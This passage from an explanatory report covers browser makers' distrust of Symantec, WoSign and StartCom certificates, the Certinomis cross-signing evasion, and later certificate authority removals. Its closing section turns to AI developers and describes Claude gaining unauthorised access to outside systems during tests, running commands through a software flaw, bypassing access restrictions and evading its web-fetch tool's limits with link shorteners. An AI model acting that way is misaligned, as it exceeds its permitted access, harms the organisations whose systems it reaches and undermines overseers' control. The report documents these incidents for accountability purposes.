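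The figure of 30,000 comes from those two numbers. It counts certificates approved by partners whom Symantec had not properly supervised, and nobody showed that all 30,000 were false. Google's announcement of 23 March blurred this distinction by describing a "continually increasing scope of misissuance" that had grown from 127 certificates to at least 30,000. Symantec protested the next day that the true number was 127 and that no consumer had been harmed. Bernoff's *Symantec deserves a certificate for shouting about Google* reproduces the statement.

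By 20 April Symantec had been through about 23,000 of the certificates, and Symantec gave Mozilla these results:

| Partner | Active certificates | Reviewed | With errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrossCert | 10,603 | 8,459 | 200 | 2.4% |
| Certisign | 13,521 | 8,685 | 34 | 0.4% |
| Certsuperior | 4,430 | 4,316 | 228 | 5.3% |
| Certisur | 2,935 | 1,550 | 12 | 0.8% |
| **Total** | **31,489** | **23,010** | **474** | **2.1%** |

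The errors included misspelt company names, missing documents, and addresses that were imprecise because Mexico City had changed its official name. Symantec reported no impostors. These results support its complaint that Google had exaggerated, but they also show that 127 was too low. They may also be too favourable, because Symantec's review of the three partners other than CrossCert relied mostly on the partners' own records, which Mozilla thought might be unreliable.

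Google's number is easier to defend as a count of the certificates Symantec could not vouch for. A browser cannot tell a well-checked certificate from a badly checked one, so Google had to decide about all of them together. The Baseline Requirements also require a CA to revoke any certificate it learns was not issued according to the rules, and poor record-keeping might be enough to trigger that requirement. Symantec refused to revoke them all, arguing that revocation disrupts the organisations that use the certificates and should be reserved for clear security risks.

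Symantec also complained that Google had singled it out when Ayer's search had turned up certificates from several CAs. The complaint had some truth to it. Rowley (2017), in *Test Certificates*, told the CA/Browser Forum that his company, DigiCert, had searched the logs after Ayer's report and found that Verizon, whose certificates DigiCert was now responsible for, had also issued improper test certificates. But by 2017 Symantec had already been through one inquiry into test certificates, and the new inquiry soon moved on to worse problems.

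### Mozilla's list of failures

Mozilla's list eventually had 17 entries. Markham (2017), in *Symantec Conclusions and Next Steps*, assessed 16 of them in April and rated six as major, two as intermediate and four as minor. He listed one for information only and struck out three, though he reinstated one of those within days after Sleevi objected. The entry he did not assess concerned three Symantec partners that had issued extended validation certificates without the necessary audits.

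Apart from the 2015 test certificates, all the major entries concerned other organisations that could issue trusted certificates because Symantec had vouched for them:

- **The partners.** CrossCert's misissued certificates made up one entry and the partners' audits another. An auditor had found that Certsuperior used poorly trained staff and an insecure network, and that its practice statement was illegible. Symantec gave it 90 days to improve but did not check the certificates it had already issued. Certisur had never had an audit against the Baseline Requirements.
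- **The US government.** From 2009 Symantec vouched for the federal government's own certificate system, parts of which had no audits. Mozilla had not accepted this system, but Firefox now trusted certificates from it. Symantec blamed browsers for ignoring restrictions written into the certificates. It let the link expire in July 2016, whereas IdenTrust, another CA with a similar link, had revoked its own within about a week of hearing from Mozilla.
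- **UniCredit.** Symantec gave this Italian bank an intermediate certificate with no technical limits. The bank repeatedly broke the rules and lacked a proper audit, but in 2016 Symantec told Mozilla that it had disclosed audits for all its intermediates. It called this an oversight. Symantec eventually ordered the bank to stop issuing certificates and revoked the intermediate when it issued another one anyway.
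- **Other large customers.** Intel, Aetna, UniCredit, Google and Apple all ran intermediates under Symantec's GeoTrust brand. Symantec's audits had noted for years that some of these customers' audit reports were missing or inadequate. Symantec agreed that getting audits from Aetna and UniCredit had taken too long.

The reinstated entry was similar. It involved intermediates connected with the government system, which at least one customer could use to issue website certificates without the right audit. Symantec said it had not intended them for websites. Mozilla replied that its policy depended on what an intermediate could do, whatever its purpose.

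The lesser entries mostly describe ordinary mistakes. In January 2016 Symantec issued five certificates with SHA-1, the outdated algorithm in the WoSign case. Customers had ordered them before the ban, and Symantec's software checked only new orders. WoSign had offered a similar excuse, but Symantec reported the problem itself, and Markham rated it minor. Symantec issued another SHA-1 certificate in February through a route its block didn't cover. Markham rated this one intermediate, because the first mistake should have led Symantec to look for others. He struck out an accusation that customers could tamper with one another's certificates, because he had no compelling evidence against Symantec's account.

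Mozilla judged that Symantec had reacted quickly to the CrossCert affair, but that only luck had kept the same thing from happening at the other partners. Mozilla also admitted some responsibility, because it had not objected when Symantec submitted audit reports that openly described several breaches. It therefore decided it could not fairly punish Symantec for those reports alone.

### Google's first proposal

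Google published its proposal on 23 March 2017, before Mozilla had finished its inquiry. It had three parts:

- **Shorter lifetimes.** From Chrome 61, Chrome would accept a new Symantec certificate only if it was valid for nine months or less. Any further bad certificate would then expire within nine months, and if Google had to take stronger measures, websites could all move to another CA within the same time.
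- **Staged rejection.** Chrome would gradually stop accepting existing certificates with long lifetimes. The limit would start at 33 months in Chrome 59 and fall to nine months in Chrome 64, so most websites would have to replace their certificates by early 2018.
- **No extended validation status.** For at least a year, Chrome would stop showing the verified company name that usually appeared next to the address. PayPal was one of the sites that would lose it.

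Google said it could not reject all of Symantec's certificates at once because too many websites depended on them. It cited Symantec's 30% share from 2015, which had since fallen, and Mozilla's finding that Symantec was responsible for 42% of the certificate checks Firefox made. Google warned that the 42% figure considerably overstated the likely impact, because it counted a busy site again at every visit and included certificates that the new limits would not affect. Symantec's roots were also among the oldest, so some old devices accepted few others. Google also argued that visitors who saw too many warnings would learn to ignore them.

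This was the first time Google had put a penalty for a CA through the public process it used for changes to Chrome's web features. Many of the replies were hostile. One website owner, who had already lost his StartCom certificates, accused Google of punishing innocent customers to hurt their supplier. Others found the schedule hard to follow. Ayer noticed that the announcement and the technical explanation calculated a certificate's age differently. One developer pointed out that the penalty was gradual only for the web as a whole, since any particular site would work one day and fail the next. He suggested showing milder warnings first. Sleevi replied that Google had considered this, but that with milder warnings browsers would still send private information over connections that might not be safe.

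Another participant asked whether Symantec could satisfy the nine-month limit by reissuing certificates based on its old checks, since CAs could reuse the results of their checks for up to 39 months. Google had said it wanted Symantec to repeat the checks, but a limit on certificate lifetimes would not by itself force Symantec to do so.

### Symantec's counterproposal

Symantec replied on 26 April with a detailed proposal. It offered an outside audit of all its active extended validation certificates so that they could keep their special status. A second outside audit would cover the certificates from its former partners. Symantec's regular audits would become quarterly until it had passed four in a row. It would sell three-month certificates to customers who wanted them, and after nine months it would check that the holders of longer ones still controlled their domains. Under the proposal,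 browsers would continue to accept all existing certificates.

Symantec based this mainly on what it had heard from big companies and government agencies. Some had built devices or mobile apps that would only connect to a server with a particular Symantec certificate, so replacing the certificate would mean rewriting the software. Some said planning a move to another CA could take months or years because they didn't know everywhere they used certificates. Symantec said these customers were absent from the public debate because they rarely let employees discuss security in public. It also claimed to secure more than 80% of the world's online shopping transactions, but did not say how it arrived at this figure.

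Richard Wang of WoSign wrote in support. He said that replacing certificates after the browsers' decision had been disastrous for his company and its customers, and that the work was still going on six months later.

The most useful criticism came from a participant who argued that more audits and promises would not solve the problem, since Symantec had often known about problems without fixing them. He also thought the danger to devices was smaller than it looked. A payment terminal or an app that does not rely on a browser's list of CAs is unaffected when a browser drops one, and Symantec could keep running its old system for such equipment. Servers that had to work with both browsers and old devices would be harder to handle. He proposed phasing out the old roots completely while Symantec built new ones, which the old roots would sign so that older software accepted them. The final plan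 was fairly close to this.

### Another company takes over issuing

Google's staff met Symantec on 12 May, and a week later Google published a very different plan, which *Google Plan for Symantec posted* (Markham, 2017) reproduces. Symantec could still sell certificates, but from 8 August an independent CA would have to check the applicants and issue the certificates. This arrangement would last until Symantec had built a new system and persuaded the main root programs to accept it. The independent CA needed at least two years' standing with Google. Google would treat any certificate it misissued on Symantec's behalf as a failure of the CA's own business, which gave the CA a strong reason to be careful. The new certificates could chain to Symantec's old roots so that they worked on old devices.

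In return, Google dropped the nine-month limit and the loss of extended validation status. New certificates could run for the usual maximum of 39 months if the independent CA had repeated all the checks, or 13 months if it relied on Symantec's. Symantec welcomed the plan as less disruptive for its customers.

Wilson was not convinced. Her most serious concerns were about the third parties Symantec had relied on, so she thought it would be safer for Symantec's own staff to check applicants, under additional audits. Markham answered that if Symantec ran the new system from the start, it would have to use some of its old infrastructure, which would defeat much of the purpose. Wilson's objection is weaker than it first appears, because the former partners answered only to Symantec, which hardly supervised them, while the independent CA would answer directly to the browser makers and could lose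 its own business.

Markham also noticed that the May plan had no date for rejecting Symantec's old system altogether. Google's final decision on 27 July supplied one. The table shows how the terms changed:

| | Google, 23 March | Symantec, 26 April | Google, 19 May | Google, 27 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who issues new certificates** | Symantec | Symantec, with more audits | An independent CA from 8 August 2017 | An independent CA from 1 December 2017 |
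| **Lifetime of new certificates** | Nine months at most | Customer's choice, with a new domain check after nine months | Up to 39 months, or 13 if based on Symantec's checks | As in May |
| **Extended validation status** | None for at least a year | Stays, with an outside audit | Stays | Stays |
| **Certificates from before 1 June 2016** | Lifetime limit falls in stages to nine months by Chrome 64 | Stay valid | Chrome rejects them in two steps, in August 2017 and January 2018 | Chrome rejects them in April 2018 |
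| **Later certificates from the old system** | Same limits | Stay valid | Stay valid if they meet Chrome's CT policy | Chrome rejects them in October 2018 |

Google softened the terms that customers would notice most. Customers kept extended validation status and normal certificate lifetimes, and they had more time to replace old certificates. But they still had to replace them, and the outcome for Symantec was harsher than the original proposal. Google's March proposal would have let Symantec keep issuing certificates from its existing system. By July, Symantec had to hand that work to another CA, and its old system had an end date.

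The first deadline moved to Chrome 66, due in April 2018, mostly because the earlier releases were badly timed. *Final Decision by Google on Symantec* (Markham, 2017) includes Google's explanation. Chrome 62, due in October 2017, would have given site owners too little warning. Chrome 63 would arrive in December, when many companies freeze changes to their websites. Test versions of Chrome 64 would overlap with the same freeze, and the preparations for Chrome 65 fell close to the new year.

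Markham had wanted the date to be 1 December 2017. Mozilla could have chosen an earlier date than Google, but sites would then have failed in Firefox while still working in Chrome. Google had noted in March that when only one browser rejects a CA, people often blame the browser. Markham said Mozilla would follow Google's date unless it decided otherwise by the end of July, and Mozilla later set its first step for May 2018.

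The consultation had changed the terms, but Google still made the decision. It skipped the approval stage of its usual public process and called the result a "product-level decision". One participant on Mozilla's list complained that Google and Symantec had negotiated in private.

### Why the line fell at 1 June 2016

The final plan separated certificates issued before 1 June 2016, when the first penalty took effect, from those issued later. From that date Symantec had to log its certificates publicly, so domain owners and researchers could look for mistakes. The older certificates had no complete public record, so if one of Symantec's partners had issued a certificate for somebody else's website in 2015, the website's owner might never have known. Google could therefore start by distrusting the certificates that outsiders could not inspect and give the owners of newer ones another six months.

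Symantec had not necessarily become more careful by June 2016. Of the 127 certificates that started the second inquiry, 106 were issued after that date. They were safer than earlier certificates only because people could find them, as Ayer had.

The order of rejection also protected Chrome against backdating, which WoSign had used. An earlier date would only make Chrome reject a Symantec certificate sooner. A later date would not be enough by itself, because under the May plan Chrome would also require proof of logging. Firefox did not yet enforce CT and had to rely on the dates in the certificates, but backdating would not have helped a certificate in Firefox either.

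### The sale to DigiCert

Symantec never built the new system. After the browser makers settled on the plan, it chose DigiCert as the independent CA and announced that it would sell its certificate business to DigiCert, according to Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017). DigiCert was to take over issuing certificates by 1 December 2017. Customers could stay with the business under its new owner or move to any other CA that the browsers accepted, but either way they would have to replace their old certificates.

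Google exempted a few intermediates under Symantec's roots. Other organisations ran these intermediates independently and had them audited. Symantec had told Mozilla in April that Google and Apple were the only companies still running intermediates under its GeoTrust program, so Google had an interest in the exemption. The exemption can still be defended on the grounds that Symantec's staff and former partners had no part in issuing certificates from those intermediates.

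The browser makers planned the withdrawal as follows. Whether websites moved in time is a separate question.

| Planned date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2017 | Chrome 62 shows a warning in its tools for web developers |
| 1 December 2017 | DigiCert takes over issuing, and Chrome will not accept later certificates from Symantec's old system |
| January 2018 | Firefox 58 shows a similar warning to developers |
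| 17 April 2018 | Chrome 66 rejects certificates issued before 1 June 2016 |
| May 2018 | Firefox 60 rejects the same certificates |
| October 2018 | Firefox 63 and Chrome 70 reject the rest of the old system, with limited exceptions |

Mozilla said its dates could change, and Google said it might bring the first rejection forward if it learned of new security risks.

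## Did distrust work, and was it fair?

Most websites replaced their Symantec certificates before the browsers rejected them, but many waited until the last few weeks. In early February 2018, ten weeks before Chrome 66, two people scanned the million most popular sites. The blogger arkadiyt (2018), in *Quantifying Untrusted Symantec Certificates*, counted 11,510 web addresses that would stop working in Chrome 66, including icloud.com and tesla.com, and another 91,627 that would stop working in Chrome 70. Helme (2018), in *Are you ready for the Symantec distrust*, found only 1,321 for Chrome 66 and 6,882 for Chrome 70.

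Arkadiyt and Helme, a security researcher, had searched differently. Arkadiyt tried to connect securely to every domain both with and without "www", so one site could count twice. Helme opened the unencrypted address and followed any redirect, so he missed sites that had a secure version but didn't send visitors to it. He called his total the tip of the iceberg. Arkadiyt's total is probably the better guide to the scale of the problem. Arkadiyt found that about 1% of the addresses that supported encryption faced the first deadline, and about 9% faced the second.

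### The two deadlines

Mozilla (2018) reported that its first step in distrusting Symantec certificates would have broken roughly 1% of websites in early March, but less than 0.15% just before Firefox 60 came out on 9 May. By then Chrome 66 had been rejecting the same certificates for three weeks, so some site owners may have replaced theirs only after visitors complained.

The final step affected more sites. In July, 3.5% of the top million sites still had certificates that Firefox 63 would reject. Rowley (2018), in *Majority of Companies Prepared for Upcoming Chrome 70 Distrust*, put the share at 1–2% in September, though his employer, DigiCert, had an interest in showing that its new customers were ready. Mozilla began rejecting the certificates in its test version of Firefox in August, and its bug tracker soon filled with reports of major sites that no longer worked.

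Mozilla then postponed the step from Firefox 63 to Firefox 64, which was planned for later that year. Mozilla's *Delaying Further Symantec TLS Certificate Distrust* reports that well over 1% of sites were still affected. Mozilla accepted that the delay carried a security risk, but thought that breaking so many sites would be worse for its users. It suspected that the sites' owners either had not heard the news, despite DigiCert's efforts to reach them, or were waiting for the announced date. Price can't have been the obstacle, because DigiCert was replacing the certificates for free.

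Google kept to its date but introduced the change gradually. An update to its *Distrust of the Symantec PKI* (2018) explains that Chrome 70, released in October, would show the warnings to a small percentage of users at first, then to all users over several weeks. Google said companies could also switch off the rejection on their own computers until 1 January 2019. Shortly before the release, Helme found 1,139 unprepared sites in the top million, a figure that BusinessGhana's *With Chrome 70 hundreds of popular websites are about to break* repeats. If he used the same method as in February, five-sixths of the sites on his list had moved in eight months.

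The penalty removed Symantec's old certificates from the web, with a delay in one browser. This eliminated a risk, but nobody knew how large it was, so it is hard to say how much safer anyone became. The inquiries had found no victim of a false Symantec certificate, and the scans counted the certificates that websites had replaced, which doesn't show how many attacks were prevented.

### How StartCom got past the cut-off

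The date cut-off against WoSign and StartCom had a gap that another CA opened within six months. Certinomis, a small French CA with a root in Firefox, gave StartCom's new certificates a second route to acceptance. It did this by cross-signing, which means signing a certificate for a key that another CA has already certified. The evasion worked as follows:

1. Mozilla had tied StartCom's cut-off to two named roots. If a certificate's path of signatures ended at one of them and its date was after 21 October 2016, Firefox rejected it.
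2. In spring 2017 StartCom created a new root, called G3, and on 7 April used it to sign new intermediates. Browsers did not have G3 on their lists. StartCom had one of its old roots sign G3 as well, but a path through the old root ran into the cut-off.
3. On 13 April Certinomis signed two of the new intermediates itself. Its versions had the same names and keys as StartCom's, so they fitted the same website certificates.
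4. A browser that had the Certinomis version could now follow a new StartCom certificate to the Certinomis root, which had no cut-off, and accept it.

*The Boon and Bane of Cross-Signing* (Hiller, Amann and Hohlfeld, 2020) reconstructs this from more than seven years of internet traffic, mostly at North American universities and research networks. It identifies 11 StartCom certificates that browsers could have accepted through Certinomis over about six months. Some of them appeared in real connections. The arrangement did not help WoSign's certificates.

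Certinomis disclosed the two intermediates on 2 August 2017, 111 days after it signed them. Rudenberg reported this to Mozilla's mailing list the same day in *StartCom cross-signs disclosed by Certinomis* (2017), linking to 46 certificates that StartCom had misissued from the intermediates, many of them improperly checked test certificates. Franck Leroy of Certinomis answered that he had held the signed intermediates back until StartCom passed an audit, so StartCom could not have used them earlier. StartCom said it had issued nothing to the public by this route. Both statements are consistent with the traffic data, because a certificate is valid if any acceptable path exists, whichever path the CA intended. Lamb told the two companies that a CA should not create a path it doesn't want used.

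Mozilla's staff did not at first see Certinomis's cross-signing of StartCom as an evasion. Wilson pointed out that established CAs often cross-sign new ones that are waiting for browsers to accept them. She would have wanted to remove Certinomis if it had signed StartCom's old roots, but signing new intermediates seemed acceptable if Certinomis made sure that StartCom followed the rules. Rudenberg asked what purpose Mozilla's conditions for StartCom's return served if StartCom could avoid them by finding a friendly CA. Mozilla later moved close to his view. StartCom's audit contained serious reservations (for instance, its audit logs were not protected against alteration), and Mozilla concluded that Certinomis had broken the spirit of the conditions, though perhaps not the letter.

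Firefox blocked both intermediates in September. Mozilla's bug report, *Certinomis* (Wilson), also records that Markham proposed a rule against cross-signing any CA under sanction. Rudenberg had accused Certinomis of breaking the rule that CAs must disclose intermediates within a week, but that rule came into force only afterwards.

### What happened to Certinomis

Certinomis remained trusted for another two years. Mozilla's *CA/Certinomis Issues* lists the cross-signing first, along with 13 bug reports about misissued certificates since 2017, gaps of up to two months between audits, and unanswered messages. In January 2019 Certinomis issued certificates to a fictitious organisation called "POUR TEST" ("for testing"). When Mozilla asked about them, Certinomis replied that this was "NOT A MISTAKE BUT A FEATURE". Symantec had lost the browsers' trust after an inquiry that began with test certificates,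 so Certinomis must have known that test certificates were a serious matter.

François Chassery, the chief executive of Certinomis, objected to the StartCom affair being raised again. He said that Certinomis had asked Mozilla's permission beforehand, had revoked the intermediates without argument and had heard nothing more about it. Mozilla replied that Certinomis had not followed the plan it had described. Chassery's objection to the delay was reasonable, and the later failures might well have led to Certinomis's removal even without the cross-signing. Its removal is therefore weak evidence that browsers punish CAs for helping others to evade a penalty.

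The decision was also easy to carry out. Thayer (2019), who led the inquiry for Mozilla, found six Certinomis certificates in a scan of the top million sites, and a participant put the total number of affected certificates at 1,381. Some belonged to French government websites, so Thayer had suggested restricting Certinomis to government domains as an alternative to removal. He ultimately recommended full removal, which he expected to reach users with Firefox 69 in September 2019.

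### Software that copied the browsers late

Many programs other than browsers check certificates, and most of them use someone else's list of roots. Android, Node.js (which runs programs on web servers) and many versions of Linux base theirs on Mozilla's. Mozilla deleted WoSign's roots from its shared list in November 2017. Android followed within about a month, Node.js in April 2018 and Amazon Linux, an operating system for Amazon's cloud servers, in February 2019. Microsoft, which keeps its own list, accepted CNNIC's roots until 2020, almost five years after Google announced their removal.

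The shared list was also cruder than the browsers' penalties. Mozilla had written the 2016 cut-off into Firefox's code, so software that copied only the list went on accepting new WoSign certificates until somebody deleted the roots. Block lists, too, protected only the software that used them. In 2011 browsers blocked a signature that Entrust, another CA, had given DigiNotar's root, but Hiller and colleagues note that programs without the block list could have accepted DigiNotar's certificates until August 2013.

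Symantec's roots caused a different problem in 2020, when Mozilla added a date cut-off for them to the shared list, as Mozilla's *CA/Additional Trust Changes* records. The Linux systems Debian and Ubuntu could not copy the cut-off because their format could only include a root or leave it out. They removed 11 of the 12 affected roots within days, but so many users complained that Debian put them back. The removal disrupted NuGet, Microsoft's service for distributing software components, which had been using the roots to check signatures on code even though Mozilla had not approved them for that purpose. Node.js skipped the update and so kept two unrelated roots that Mozilla had removed at the same time.

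*No Root Store Left Behind* proposes that root program operators attach to each root a small piece of code that specifies exactly which certificates to accept, and that other software run this code. Without a remedy like this, a graded penalty protects people who use an up-to-date browser but does much less for software that runs in the background.

### Later removals

Several CAs have been removed since the penalties of 2015 to 2018, so those penalties may not have deterred other CAs from breaking the rules. The table compares some of these later removals.

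| CA | Main complaint | Penalty | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certinomis, 2019 | Repeated misissuance, gaps in audits, slow replies | Mozilla removed its root | About four months |
| TrustCor, 2022 | Apparent ties to a company that distributed spyware | Mozilla and Microsoft set date cut-offs | Under a month from the first public complaint |
| Entrust, 2024 | Repeated breaches and unkept promises to improve | Chrome set a date cut-off, and Mozilla followed | About four and a half months for Chrome |
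| Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock, 2025 | Repeated breaches and unkept promises to improve | Chrome set a date cut-off | Two months |

Mozilla also removed the Spanish CA Camerfirma in 2021, after a long series of misissued certificates.

The TrustCor case differed from the earlier ones because it concerned the CA's connections rather than the certificates it issued. gHacks' *Mozilla and Microsoft distrust TrustCor root certificates in their browsers* (2022) describes the main allegation. Joel Reardon, a professor at the University of Calgary, and others argued on Mozilla's forum that TrustCor appeared to be linked to Measurement Systems, a company whose code had put spyware into Android apps. Microsoft's cut-off was 1 November and Mozilla's was 30 November, so customers had almost no warning.

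Entrust's case most resembles Symantec's. Entrust was a long-established American CA with large corporate customers, and it lost Google's confidence after a series of failures, none of them disastrous on its own. Google announced the penalty in June 2024 and later moved the cut-off from 31 October to 11 November. Entrust arranged for another CA to issue certificates for its customers, then sold its certificate business to Sectigo, formerly Comodo's certificate arm. Chunghwa Telecom, from Taiwan, and Netlock, from Hungary, received the same kind of penalty in 2025 for much the same reasons.

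Google was gentler with these CAs' customers than with Symantec's. Chrome accepted their existing certificates until they expired, so website owners only needed a new CA when they renewed. This was possible because the rules had cut the maximum certificate lifetime from 39 months in 2017 to 398 days by 2024. Under the 2017 limit, waiting for Symantec's certificates to expire would have left them in use until about 2020. Chrome also took each certificate's date from its SCT, so a CA could not backdate certificates as WoSign had. Together, shorter lifetimes and compulsory logging let Google penalize a large CA with little disruption to websites.

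### Did the penalties deter anyone?

The list of later cases can't show whether distrust deterred other CAs. Each removal shows that one CA was not deterred enough, but the list leaves out breaches that CAs avoided out of fear. Detection also improved over the same years. Chrome began to require logging from every CA in 2018, and volunteers ran automatic checks on the logs, so known breaches could rise even while CAs were becoming more careful. There is also no comparison group of CAs that faced the same monitoring without the threat of removal. A better test would track serious misissuance per million certificates before and after each penalty, and compare CAs that had reason to feel threatened with those that did not.

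The reactions of individual CAs are mixed evidence on whether distrust made CAs more careful. Comodo and the Polish CA Certum revoked their cross-signatures for WoSign when Mozilla acted in 2016, and DigiCert searched the logs for its own test certificates after Ayer's report on Symantec. But Certinomis cross-signed StartCom six months after the cut-off and was still issuing test certificates two years after the Symantec scandal. StartCom had the strongest reason to be careful, since its readmission depended on it, but it misissued certificates from a brand-new system. Mozilla thought it compared poorly with the CAs that Google and Amazon had recently set up, and said that many of its faults were due to poor practice rather than a lack of money. Some CAs may not be competent enough to do better, even under threat of distrust.

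Even if removing a careless CA doesn't deter others, it moves that CA's customers to CAs that browser makers still trust.

### The website owners who paid

The most common complaint was that the penalties fell on people who had done nothing wrong. On the public list where Google had posted its March 2017 proposal, the website owner who had already lost his StartCom certificates said that StartCom had charged him less than a tenth of what the big American CAs did, and that no other CA sold an equivalent product. He thought it very unlikely that any Symantec certificate would ever harm anyone. He thought Google should have made Symantec repeat its checks under supervision and left the websites alone. Another participant replied that affected owners should blame Symantec and switch to another CA.

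TuneTheWeb's *Thoughts on Google versus Symantec* makes the case more carefully. Its author helped run a site with a certificate from Thawte, one of Symantec's brands, and expected thousands of hours of work for companies whose only mistake was to pick a popular supplier. Symantec's first penalty, the logging requirement, had already hurt his users. Because of a bug, copies of Chrome that had gone about ten weeks without an update stopped accepting Symantec's newer certificates. Customers reported that they could not log in to his company's mobile app, and his team took weeks to find the cause. Even then, they could only ask customers to update their phones.

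Google argued that every website owner relies on CAs to issue certificates for a domain only when the domain's owner asks, so sparing Symantec's customers would have left everyone else at risk of unauthorised certificates. That justifies replacing the certificates, but it doesn't establish who should pay for the work. DigiCert supplied free replacements, but Symantec's customers still had to install them at their own expense.

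The final plan partly met the protesters' demands. An independent CA repeated the checks, as the StartCom customer had wanted, and owners had almost nine months before the first deadline and about fifteen before the second. The bug is harder to excuse, because Google caused it while enforcing a penalty and the people it hurt had no say.

### Google as judge and competitor

Google announced its own CA, Google Trust Services, in January 2017, the same month Ayer reported Symantec's test certificates. Google Trust Services has since become one of the largest CAs. *Assessing SSL/TLS Certificate Centralization* (Azevedo, Scheid and colleagues, 2025) examined popular websites in two groups, the European Union and a group made up of Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. Google had issued about a fifth of the certificates in each group, second only to Let's Encrypt. DigiCert, which had bought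 Symantec's certificate business, had issued 8% in the first group and 6% in the second.

These shares don't show that Google profited from Symantec's removal. Google's CA was set up to serve its own products, and the market had in any case moved towards free, automated certificates, with Let's Encrypt alone accounting for more than 40% in both groups. But Google did have a stake in the exemption for independently run intermediates. *What's in a Name?* (Ma, 2021) lists six that belonged to Apple and one that belonged to Google. Mozilla argued that the companies running them would suffer significant hardship without the exemption, but many of Symantec's ordinary customers could have argued the same.

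TuneTheWeb suspected a different motive. Earlier in 2017 the same Google engineer had proposed limiting all certificates to 12 months, and the CA/Browser Forum had voted this down. Chrome's security team also had a low opinion of extended validation. The March proposal targeted both long certificate lifetimes and extended validation at Symantec, so it looked like a way to impose what Google had failed to get by agreement. The suspicion was reasonable at the time, but Google dropped both demands in May, which it probably wouldn't have done if they had been the purpose.

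The best answer to the charge that Google acted out of self-interest is that Mozilla, which sells no certificates, investigated Symantec in public and reached a similar conclusion. Mozilla is an imperfect check because it earns much of its income from a search agreement with Google, and Google's Sleevi advised Mozilla's root program. But anyone could examine the evidence, and Symantec disputed the interpretation more than the facts.

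### No neutral appeal

Symantec argued with Google and won better terms, but it had no independent body to appeal to. The same organisations wrote much of the rules, investigated the breach and chose the penalty.

Grindal and colleagues offer the fullest defence of leaving such decisions to private organisations. They treat reliable identification of websites as a public good because one person's use of it takes nothing from anyone else and browser makers choose not to restrict access to it. Economists used to assume that only the state could supply enough of such goods. Grindal and colleagues argue that supplying them requires collective action, which companies can also organise, and that governments are poorly placed to do it here because they are among the main attackers on the internet and seldom trust one another. Individual users could not do it either, because CAs have signed for one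 another so often that nobody can easily tell what rejecting one would involve.

This is a good argument against handing root programs to governments, but a less convincing defence of how root programs punish CAs. The study relies mainly on the Forum's votes, its attendance records from 2013 to 2022 and ten interviews with some of its most active participants, balanced between browser makers and CAs. The researchers did not set out to interview website owners or ordinary users, who bore much of the burden. And the Forum votes on the rules for issuing certificates, not on whether to remove a CA. An outside reviewer with a short deadline could, for example, have examined Google's figure of 30,000 certificates without any government gaining control of the list of trusted CAs. The review would have taken time, and in an emergency like DigiNotar's it would have had to follow the removal.

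Azevedo and colleagues raise a related worry about national dependence. American CAs had issued more than three-quarters of the certificates in each of the two groups they studied. After Western sanctions led CAs to revoke many Russian sites' certificates, Russia set up its own CA, which Chrome and Firefox do not accept. A government that considers such a decision political has no neutral body to appeal to either.

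### Decisions behind closed doors

Apple and Microsoft attracted less criticism than Google, largely because they published less about their decisions. Google complained in March 2017 that it could not predict what they would do about Symantec, since neither announced changes in trust beforehand. Both published plans the following year, after Google and Mozilla had settled theirs. *Position Paper* (Purushothaman, Thompson and Abdou, 2022) found the same difference in openness in how the companies admit CAs. Mozilla discussed applications on a public forum, Microsoft published detailed requirements but made the final decision internally, and Apple explained least.

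When a company decides privately, outsiders cannot check whether it has treated two CAs alike, or why it has kept one that others removed. Microsoft still accepted Certinomis's root in early 2021, and Apple still had one of StartCom's on its list. One could still defend private decisions as quicker, and as less harmful to a CA that turns out to be innocent.

In practice this secrecy affects few websites. Purushothaman and colleagues found that Microsoft's list had 432 roots and Mozilla's had 158. But when they counted the website and other end-user certificates that at least one of Microsoft, Mozilla and Apple trusted, about 585,000 in total, they found that all three trusted all but a few hundred. A website needs a certificate that works in every major browser, so the strictest root program usually decides which CAs can stay in business. Apple and Microsoft could therefore leave the public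 argument, and most of the blame, to Google and Mozilla.

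## What has followed when AI developers fell short of their safety commitments?

Browser makers could punish Symantec and WoSign because every certificate authority had to follow the same rules and outsiders could search public certificate logs for breaches. AI developers mostly write their own rules, and there is no similar log of their safety practices. Anyone checking a developer has to combine its own reports, outside reviews and, more recently, court filings.

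California made part of this record compulsory in 2025 with SB 53, which requires AI companies with annual revenue of $500 million or more to publish a safety framework and forbids them from making misleading statements about whether they comply with it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, explains that the state trusts developers to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while government bodies get the power to check. Developers therefore still choose most of what their frameworks require.

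The shortfalls made public in 2025 and 2026 fall into four categories: late records, missed commitments, rewritten commitments and inaccurate statements. Some cases fall into more than one.

### Late records

Lateness is usually the easiest shortfall to prove, because it only requires comparing two dates. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published a safety report about three weeks later, explaining that the first release had been experimental. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking a pledge it had made at a summit in Seoul. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and promised to finish it within three months, but took six. Both companies were criticized, but neither is known to have faced further consequences.

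It is hard to tell whether a developer has reported an incident late, because outsiders seldom know when it happened or when the developer noticed. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

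Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on 9 September 2026, added a fourth incident, from January. The company's first search had covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed others in which the model had internet access. Staff found these in August while preparing material for METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. It found no other case of similar severity.

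Symantec also undercounted its test certificates at first, in 2015. Anthropic deserves some credit for finding and correcting its own omission within six weeks. But Google could check Symantec's count because the certificates were in public logs, whereas the public can't search Anthropic's transcripts.

A month later the company disclosed a further group of incidents, which it considered much less serious, in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had done four kinds of things:

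- It exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website.
- It got around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token.
- It used link-shortening services to evade the limits on its own tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. It said the cases had "minimal real-world impact". It did not name the organisations, partly because they had asked it not to.

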